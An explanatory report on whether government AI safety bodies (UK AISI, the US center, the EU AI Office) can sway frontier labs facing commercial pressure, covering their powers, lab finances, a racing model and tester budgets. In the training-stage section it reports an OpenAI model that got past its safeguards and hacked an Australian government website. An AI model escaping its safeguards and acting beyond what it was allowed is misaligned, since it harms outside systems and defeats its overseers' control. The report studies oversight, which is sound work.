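# Can government AI safety bodies influence frontier AI companies under commercial pressure?

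## Who are the public AI safety bodies, and what would count as influence?

Public AI safety bodies are government units that test or supervise the most capable AI models. Governments set up the first ones in 2023, a year after ChatGPT made such models widely available. The companies that train these models, called frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In most countries, a lab decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release, while investors wait for returns and rivals prepare their own launches. Whether a public body can change that decision depends partly on its powers and partly on what counts as a change.

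### Two testers and a supervisor

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, according to Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the minister then responsible promised that the work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department that housed the institute. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government.

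The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation. It tests leading models before and after launch, and lists among its resources early access to models and "close collaborations with AI companies" that give it a privileged view of how those companies develop them. No law requires companies to provide this access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AISI is "not a regulator" and that, as long as cooperation is voluntary, a company may withhold a model until launch, keep an incident to itself, or carry on as planned after AISI objects on safety grounds. The government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but did not give it the power to compel companies to cooperate. At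 the end of November, Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The American counterpart has had three names, so this report calls it "the US center". The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a move away from "safety", as FedScoop noted in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*).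 By October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI's task is broader than safety. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list five focus areas, including the secure deployment of American models, the adoption of AI across the American economy and the tracking of competition with China. The center is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, and this work also depends on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluation before and after release, and their aims include "voluntary product improvements". In August the White House finalised a wider framework for testing frontier models, which is also voluntary. Officials had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for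 testing AI models remains hidden*.

The European Commission's AI Office, founded in 2024, differs in that it supervises general-purpose models under a statute, the EU AI Act. The Act imposes duties on any company that places such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the Commission, working through the Office, has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, requiring changes and imposing fines.

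| | AISI | US center | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | Announced November 2023 | 2024 |
| Parent | Cabinet Office (science department until July 2026) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Main task | Tests models, researches safeguards, advises government | Tests models, develops standards, serves as industry's contact point | Supervises general-purpose models |
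| Basis of its work with labs | Agreements | Agreements | EU AI Act |
| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it order changes? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Can it fine? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |

The table is not a ranking of influence, because a body may never use a legal power it holds, and a lab may act on a tester's advice that it was free to ignore. Determining which of these happens requires knowing when in a model's life cycle outsiders can give input.

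### The path from training to release

A lab first trains a model for weeks or months on very large quantities of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Public bodies have little part in this stage, although harm can already begin here. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times. An outsider with authority could insist on stronger containment or stop a training run, but in the United States public bodies only offer advice. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation, which the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. One of them is that a training run, an evaluation or a deployment should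 start only when the lab's own leadership is satisfied with the risk.

Next, the lab's staff try to elicit dangerous abilities from the model, for instance in hacking or biology, and compare the results with thresholds from the lab's own safety policy. They also build safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests and answers. Employees may already be using the model for their own work, so tests done before release may not come before first use. An outsider could set the thresholds or check the lab's assessment against them. Evidence to the Commons committee suggests that companies currently apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

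AISI and the US center, CAISI, can influence labs mainly by testing their models. The lab gives the tester a version of the model before launch. CAISI has explained that developers frequently give it a version with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can measure what the model could do for someone who had got round its refusals. A tester may also attack the safeguards themselves to find out how hard they are to get round. The tester then reports its findings to the lab. Under a voluntary agreement, the tester depends on the lab to provide the model, allow enough time to examine it, and respond to the results.

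The company's executives decide whether and how to release a model. They can release it to everyone, give it only to selected customers, hold it back until engineers have fixed something, or drop it. A voluntary body can advise them, and ministers can appeal to them. In October 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the labs, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Only a body with legal power over the market could order a company to withhold a model.

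After release, the lab watches for misuse and incidents, and public bodies can test the model again. If the lab runs the model on its own servers, it can still tighten a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model. These measures don't work reliably for an open-weight model, because the developer has published its internal numbers for anyone to download and copies stay in circulation whatever the developer later decides. For these models, the release decision is the last point at which outsiders can do much. Monitoring also depends on reports of what went wrong. The October practices recommend that labs share incidents and near-misses with the US center, but sharing is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

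The committee's MPs want a new regulator, separate from AISI, with powers that AISI appears to lack. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, require independent checks of a lab's safety claims, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service already running. AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would issue the orders.

### Influence and leverage

Influence here means that a lab made a different decision than it would have made at the same moment, under the same commercial pressure, had the public body not existed. A meeting, a signed agreement or a completed test may lead to influence but does not count as influence by itself.

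Leverage is the ability to change a lab's decision by imposing a loss on it or withholding a benefit from it. Suppose that releasing a model now, rather than after a repair, is worth *b* to the lab. A public body can impose a loss *c* if the lab goes ahead, and the lab puts the probability that it will do so at *p*. If the lab cares only about expected loss, the body has leverage when *p* × *c* is greater than *b*. A huge fine that the lab doesn't expect the regulator to levy may therefore give less leverage than a modest one that is certain. Commercial pressure raises *b*, which makes it harder for the body to have leverage.

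AISI and the US center cannot fine companies or forbid them from acting, so they would have to penalize them in some other way, perhaps through an unfavorable report that reaches customers or ministers. They can also withhold help that a company wants. The US center's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and a company may value weapons expertise that it could not easily hire.

A safety body can sometimes influence a lab without leverage. A lab that would rather not ship a particular flaw will often fix it once somebody points it out. Influence is harder when the lab understands the finding and still prefers to launch on schedule. Information alone won't change the lab's decision then, and sceptics of voluntary testing will want evidence from such cases.

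Changes also differ a good deal in what they cost the lab. A five-step scale separates them:

1. The lab learns something about its model that it did not know.
2. It repairs a safeguard, for example a filter that a tester managed to get past.
3. It restricts who gets the model, or who gets the version with the most dangerous abilities.
4. It delays the release.
5. It cancels the release.

The first step doesn't strictly meet the definition, since knowledge alone doesn't change a decision. It is included because voluntary testers mainly produce information, and they usually reach the higher steps through this one. The steps are ordered by their usual cost to the company. A repair may take engineers a few days, a restriction means giving up customers, and a cancelled release writes off much of the money spent on the model. The benefit to the public need not follow the same order. Repairing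 a filter on a model with hundreds of millions of users might prevent more harm than delaying a release by two weeks. The upper steps also overlap, since a delay with no end date is much like a cancellation.

### Whose influence, and how would anyone know?

Governments can influence companies in many ways, most of which don't involve model testing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The department also houses the US center, but Anthropic's response to the restrictions is evidence of the effect of export law and little evidence of the center's influence, unless the center's findings led to the restrictions. The test is whether the lab would have made the same decision if the safety body hadn't existed but the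 rest of the government had. If so, the influence came from elsewhere. If officials would never have acted without the body's test results, the body shares credit with the office that used its leverage over the company, because the results gave that office a reason to act.

A safety body can also influence its own government without changing any lab's decisions. In November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham quoted their conclusion to a parliamentary committee and called for an international accord, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This effect on a prime minister becomes influence over a lab only if a lab later decides differently because of it.

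In Washington, the safety body has become harder to distinguish from the rest of government. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. In November, former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). If a lab changes course after a call from such an official, an outsider would struggle to tell whether it is responding to a test result or to the president's displeasure.

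Influence is difficult to attribute, even with a single public body and no politics. In a hypothetical case, a public tester tells a lab on Monday that an odd phrasing gets past its filter on chemical weapons. The lab fixes the filter by Wednesday and publicly thanks the tester. But the lab's own team was working through similar phrasings and might have found the flaw a week later, so it is unclear whether the public body had influence.

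The tester's influence depends partly on the launch date. If the launch was a month away, the public would probably have received the same repaired model either way, and the tester saved the lab a week. If it was three days away, the public would have used the flawed version for at least four days before the lab's team noticed. The tester's influence also depends on how likely the lab was to find the flaw itself. Suppose there was a 70% chance that the lab would have found and fixed it before launch. The tester then deserves credit for 30% of a repair. Ten such reports would add up to about three repairs that would not otherwise have reached the public in time, although a simple count of flaws reported and fixed would give ten.

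Some evidence could settle the case, or come close. The lab's dated bug records would show whether its staff had already logged the flaw, and its written test plan would show whether they were due to try that kind of phrasing before launch. A small experiment would be better still. The lab would pass the tester's report to a separate repair group, withhold it from its own testers until launch, and count how many of the reported flaws they find unaided. For the higher steps of the scale, the useful documents are the release schedules from before and after the tester's report, and the minutes of the meeting where the lab changed them. Comparing a lab's releases before and after it signs a testing agreement would help less, because the models, the threats and the lab's own methods all change over the same months.

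Counting can also understate a body's influence. A lab that expects a public tester next month may fix its filters beforehand, so the tester finds no flaws to report even though the body has changed the lab's behaviour. Detecting this influence would require knowing how carefully the lab prepares models that no outsider will see.

Nearly all of this evidence is held by the labs, or by testers who have agreed to keep it confidential. The public mostly sees statements, and both sides have reasons to overstate the tester's influence. The lab looks responsible when it credits a government tester, and the tester has a budget to defend. A statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. If a company admits that it would have launched on a given date and that a public body's finding cost it a month of sales, that is much better evidence of influence than a statement thanking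 the body for a repair.

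## Why do AI companies release models so quickly?

AI companies release models quickly because recent models bring in most of their income, while their largest bills are due on dates fixed long in advance. Training a frontier model and running it for customers both require "compute", meaning chips and the data centres that house them. A lab orders compute a year or more before it knows what the finished model will earn. Investors cover the shortfall and expect growth in return. These pressures determine *b*, the value to a lab of releasing a model now rather than repairing it first.

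Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because the company published detailed accounts before it went public in November 2026. OpenAI has released only selected figures, and newspapers got many of the others from unnamed sources. Google and Meta can pay for AI with money from their other businesses, so a late model threatens them less.

### Bills that arrive on fixed dates

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to 30 September 2027, and about half of the total is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Other published totals are much lower, partly because some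 leave out leases or contracts that Anthropic can still cancel.

Anthropic owes much of this money even if it leaves the chips idle, so holding back a model would not reduce those payments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters finding, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, that Anthropic could not cancel, or would have to pay regardless of use, about 80% of a planned $518 billion. One supplier, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the promised capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, according to terms quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

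Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It has been offering businesses cheaper usage if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

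The timing of Anthropic's purchases makes this mismatch worse. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and estimates that its five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so it needs much more revenue just to pay for the contracts it has signed.

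These payments make growth necessary, but they are not a cost of delay, because they are the same whether a model launches on the first of the month or the last. One late model would not bankrupt the company. At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would cover nearly two years of commitments at the 2027 rate, before wages and other costs.

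### New models earn most of the money

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Older models lose value quickly because rivals overtake them and prices fall. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20% in September. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

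OpenAI's autumn sales suggest how much revenue a disappointing model can cost a company. Sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, but its successor, GPT-6.2, had a lacklustre debut. OpenAI ended November with a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own outlook. This account comes from unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal report, carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The only figure on the record is from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, who said in an interview that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September.

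Anthropic had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145% to 45% in the third quarter. thezvi attributes this to a period when its models were less useful than their rivals, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. Neither case separates the effect of model quality from that of prices or sales effort, but both suggest that better models help sales. Executives who read their own sales figures this way will want to release the next model soon.

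Some customers switch easily, but the most valuable work can stay with an established supplier. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there.

Customers also put pressure on companies' safeguards. In September, Anthropic advertised new models whose filters would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% less often per session for some users on cybersecurity. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Fewer interventions could mean that a filter has become more accurate or laxer. One reason to have an outsider test the filter is that we can't tell which from the count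 alone.

### Investors and the stock market

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, the largest stock-market debut on record, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher that day, later dipped below $83, and were 45% above that price on 3 December. Google and Amazon, which sell Anthropic much of its compute, hold nearly 10% and 11% of the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). They therefore benefit from Anthropic's growth as both suppliers and shareholders.

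OpenAI is still preparing its own listing. In June it announced that it had filed confidentially (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026)). It originally hoped to list in 2026, but by December it was working towards the first half of 2027. It was also struggling to raise up to $20 billion from private investors, after seeking $30 billion at a higher valuation in September. Six unnamed people gave the Financial Times this account, which Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) summarises.

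OpenAI's planned listing has already changed what the company asks of its staff. On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, told them in a memo that a public company would face closer scrutiny of its business results and that most projects should aim to produce something within about six months. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report of the memo. A six-month target leaves little room for two-year safety research projects unless management exempts them.

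| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Aims for first half of 2027† |
| Valuation | About $1.3 trillion at first-day close | $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round† |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | About $10 billion† |
| Operating loss, latest quarter | $567 million | About $13.5 billion† |
| Compute commitments | $900.9 billion, running to 2045 | About $750 billion by 2030† |
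| Cash and similar assets | $131.7 billion in June, before listing | More than $130 billion in September |

† Press reports rather than published accounts; most rest on unnamed sources.

The revenue figures are not fully comparable. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full price of some sales made through cloud companies and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. This difference is too small to account for the gap in losses. OpenAI depends more on new money, and a successful launch is one of the few things it can show investors before a funding round closes.

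### What a month of delay costs

If a new model raised revenue by 20% at a lab with a run rate of $65 billion, slightly below what Anthropic's third-quarter revenue implies, the lab would gain $13 billion a year. A 30-day delay would defer 30/365 of that gain, or about $1.1 billion. The 20% is a guess, so the table shows results for other percentages, and also for a lab with OpenAI's reported run rate.

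| Assumed rise in revenue | Deferred over 30 days at $65 billion | Deferred over 30 days at $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.27 billion | $0.21 billion |
| 10% | $0.53 billion | $0.41 billion |
| 20% | $1.07 billion | $0.82 billion |
| 40% | $2.14 billion | $1.64 billion |

Revenue overstates the loss, because serving customers costs money. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. On that basis, losing $1.1 billion in revenue would leave Anthropic about $700 million worse off.

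A 30-day delay can also lose revenue permanently, not just defer it. If every later model slips by the same 30 days, the lab's whole sales curve moves back a month. But if the next model arrives on its original date, the delayed one spends a month less as the lab's best product, and the lab loses the extra sales from that month. For a model that earns most of its money in six months, that is about a sixth of its best-selling period.

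Customers who leave for good can cost a company more than the $1.1 billion cost of the deferral. If customers worth 2% of revenue, or $1.3 billion a year, move to a rival during the delay, the loss exceeds $1.1 billion after about ten months. If they come back after seven weeks, the loss is only about $175 million. A customer who signs a three-year contract with a rival during a one-month delay is gone for three years, so a badly timed delay can cost more as labs persuade more businesses to sign long contracts.

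A lab with over $130 billion in the bank can afford any of these sums, but it may not want to pay them. On the central assumption, if the lab thinks a public body is 50% likely to carry out a threat, the threatened loss must exceed $2.1 billion to outweigh the deferred revenue. A body without such a threat can still secure much smaller changes. Delaying a launch by three days to fix a filter defers about $107 million, and if the tester reports the flaw early enough, the engineers can fix it before launch without deferring any revenue.

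### A race in which each firm cuts safety

These calculations treat a lab as if it were alone with its customers. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), modelled what happens when each firm also has to think about what the others will do. Their model is a game between *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI, and it has these variables:

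- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than corner-cutting.
- *s* is the level of safety precautions a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI, if it wins, causes no disaster.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

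The team with the highest capability minus safety precautions (*c* − *s*) wins, so precautions slow a team down. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster, where *e* is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe win than its own.

In one example, two firms know each other's capability, which is 0.9 for firm A and 0.7 for firm B, and enmity is 0.8. If A takes full precautions, its score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. B can beat that with precautions just under 0.8, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.8, compared with 0.2 if it lets A win. B therefore cuts its precautions, and A has to cut its own to stay ahead.

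This continues until B no longer gains by winning, which happens when A's precautions equal the capability gap divided by enmity, 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. To overtake A, B would have to cut its own precautions to 0.05. That would give B a 5% chance of a safe victory, which is worth no more to it than a 25% chance of a safe victory by A, which B values at 0.2 of its own (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05). A therefore wins, with a 75% chance of disaster. Both firms would prefer a race in which A won with full precautions, but neither can bring that about alone. Doubling the gap to 0.4, or halving enmity, raises A's precautions to 0.5.

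More rivals generally make things worse. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each team chooses precautions of *μ* / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* at 1 and enmity (*e*) at 0.8, each team chooses 0.625 when there are two teams and 0.25 when there are five. Each extra competitor lowers a team's chance of winning, so the team has less to lose from risking its own victory by cutting precautions.

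Knowing rivals' capabilities also increases the danger. In the two-firm case, the winner's average precautions fall from 0.625 to about 0.41 when each firm knows both firms' capabilities. A firm that knows it has a large lead can take more precautions, but close races are more common, and firms that know they are in one cut precautions sharply. Today's labs publish benchmark scores at launch and can try each other's products the same day, so they are closer to the case where firms know each other's capabilities.

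AI companies themselves cite competition to explain their choices. Anthropic warned investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals with fewer restrictions, Yeni Şafak reports. When the company dropped a pledge to pause in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

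In the same game, suppose a public body requires both firms to keep precautions at 0.8 or more. B then can't score above 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so A can take almost full precautions and still win, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to nearly zero. If the rule binds only A, B can win with precautions just under 0.6. That is still safer than no rule, but A loses the race, so it has good reason to oppose a rule that doesn't bind its rivals. This assumes the public body can measure *s*, which is far harder with real models than in the game.

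### When the lead lasts seven weeks

The model's weakest assumption, at least for today's market, is that one winner takes everything. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single capabilities index. It found that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026 and that the median leader kept it for about seven weeks, so a lab that falls behind can be ahead again within about two months.

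That should weaken the reason to cut corners. A lab that misses a turn in the lead loses some sales, which is much less than losing the whole race. OpenAI's autumn supports this reading. Its run rate stopped growing after the weak debut of GPT-6.2 but didn't collapse, so new customers and higher spending made up for any customers who left in those two months.

However, teams in the model skimp on safety once, while in a market without a final winner each launch starts the contest again, so firms never reach a point where they can relax. Any lab that releases a dangerous AI system can also cause harm, even if it is in third or fourth place. If each of the 17 changes of leader had carried an independent 1% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident would have been about 16%.

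Labs may still see the race as winner-takes-all, because some people in the industry expect that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building better AI systems and that the first lab to reach this point will pull away from the rest. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this its core business plan and warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails. Seven-week leads are poor evidence against this belief because they come from the period before AI systems do most of that work. A lab that holds the belief will act as if the race has a final winner even while the rankings keep changing, so persuading it to wait a month is harder than the $1.1 billion figure suggests.

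### Commercial reasons for caution

Commerce rewards reliability as well as speed. Anthropic earns about 80% of its revenue from business usage, and nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with it, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. A bank that lets a model change its software needs the model to behave consistently, and may lose more from one deleted database than it gains from a slightly more capable model. Launching GPT-6.2 also did not lift OpenAI's sales as planned. If a lab uses an extra month to make a better product, the added sales may cover the cost of the delay.

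Customers mainly want protection for themselves, though. A bank cares whether a model damages the bank's records, but has little commercial reason to care whether the model helps a stranger design a pathogen. Some measures that protect outsiders also reduce sales. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion on nine months of revenue, some of it probably from rival labs copying the answers of Anthropic's models. Stricter enforcement would lose Anthropic some of that money.

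Accidents can cost sales too, but a delay pays for itself only if it makes an accident much less likely. If an accident would cost the lab in the earlier example 5% of its revenue for a year, or $3.25 billion, then a delay costing $1.1 billion is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of an accident by about 33 percentage points. If the accident would cost 20% of revenue, a reduction of 8 points is enough. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, which Anthropic lists among its risks, and harm to outsiders that the lab never has to pay for.

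A scandal can cost a company more once its shares are publicly traded. Anthropic must now tell its investors about serious risks. The first of the 88 in its prospectus is that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also conceded that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the list also includes the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. At the first day's closing price, a 10% fall in the shares would erase about $130 billion in market value, far more than the deferred revenue in any row of the table above. The seven founders own about a tenth of the company, so they would bear about a tenth of that loss.

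Anthropic's founders can also resist shareholders who want faster launches. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company's legal form also requires it to weigh its public purpose against investors' returns. These arrangements protect the founders' ability to make cautious decisions but give them no reason to do so, and the founders get richer if the company grows fast.

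So far, executives have seen investors penalize slow growth more clearly than dangerous releases. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, but at no more than $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. In December, news that OpenAI had missed a revenue target contributed to a technology sell-off in which South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% in a day, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. Investors' expectations don't settle every decision, however, since labs paused some training in 2026 after safety incidents.

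## Do the public bodies have the money, staff and independence they need?

Public testers examine products made by companies that spend far more than they do. The US center receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic owes its suppliers an average of about $10 million every 75 minutes in the year to September 2027. But a tester doesn't have to build a model, so it is more useful to judge its budget by what it can do with the money.

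### Budgets, staff and pay

Congress has given the US center $10 million a year for three years in a row, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center will also use a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years, which brings its 2026 total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A House bill would raise the yearly amount from Congress to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million.

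AISI has £66 million a year, or about $89 million. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing frontier models. The extra £120 million that the government promised in October 2026 should widen its lead, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state the period over which it will be spent. If AISI gets the money over three years on top of its current budget, it will have about 14 times the US center's appropriation.

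The AI Office started with €46.5 million, less than half of AISI's initial £100 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It also has well over 100 responsibilities under the AI Act, many of them unrelated to frontier models.

AISI employed about 250 people in August 2025, and its website lists more than 100 technical staff. The US center has less than a third as many employees as AISI. The AI Office has more than 140, but few of them work on the most advanced models. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office's safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the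 number at 36, and *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* (tportal) put it at 37.

A neighbouring unit handles regulation and compliance. The two units had 71 people in August and expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). That would bring the total to about 111. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the two units. A panel of 60 independent scientists also supports the Office, but outside advisers can't replace full-time evaluators.

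Pay explains part of the shortage. In autumn 2025 the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes, while technical staff at leading labs could easily earn seven figures. Hiring is also slow, and candidates sometimes take other jobs during the months they wait. Candidates must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. AISI can pay more than the usual civil-service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two AI Office employees moved to AISI in 2025.

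Some experts take a pay cut to join these bodies. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, where he is chief scientist, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at the US center. But the center can't rely on finding enough such people for a large staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector. At $1 million a person, the center's whole appropriation would pay for ten of them.

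| Comparison | Amounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's yearly budget to the US center's appropriation | $89 million to $10 million | About 9 to 1 |
| AISI's yearly budget to the US center's funding with the loan | $89 million to $15 million | About 6 to 1 |
| AISI's staff to the US center's | | More than 3 to 1 |
| Seven-figure lab package to the top AI Office salary advertised | $1 million or more to $120,000 | At least 8 to 1 |
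| Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027 to AISI's yearly budget | $70.7 billion to $89 million | About 800 to 1 |
| The same commitments to the US center's appropriation | $70.7 billion to $10 million | About 7,000 to 1 |

The last two ratios exaggerate the testers' disadvantage. Anthropic uses most of that compute to develop models and serve customers, and a tester does neither. A fairer comparison would use what a lab spends on testing its own models and safeguards. If that were 1% of Anthropic's commitments, it would come to about $700 million, or nearly eight times AISI's budget. The 1% is only an illustration, but the real gap is probably much smaller than 800 to 1 and still large.

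### Which shortage matters most

Government testers have less of five things than labs do: money, skilled people, compute, access to the model and its training record, and time before release. A government can provide money and use it to hire people and get compute, although slowly. The lab decides how much access and time to give testers, unless a law requires it to provide them.

Compute is probably AISI's least serious shortage. It has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, though it shares the machines with other researchers and that figure is the programmes' total value, not a yearly budget. When a lab keeps its model on its own servers, at least part of the test has to run there, so the number of queries the lab allows can matter more than the number of chips AISI has. A tester needs its own chips mainly for testing open-weight models and researching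 safeguards.

Access includes seeing a model's training record as well as sending the model questions. The record covers the training data, earlier versions of the model and the behaviour the lab rewarded. A model might do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, or refuse dangerous requests only when they resemble the ones its developers used to train it. A tester that sees only the model's answers will struggle to tell these cases from real safety.

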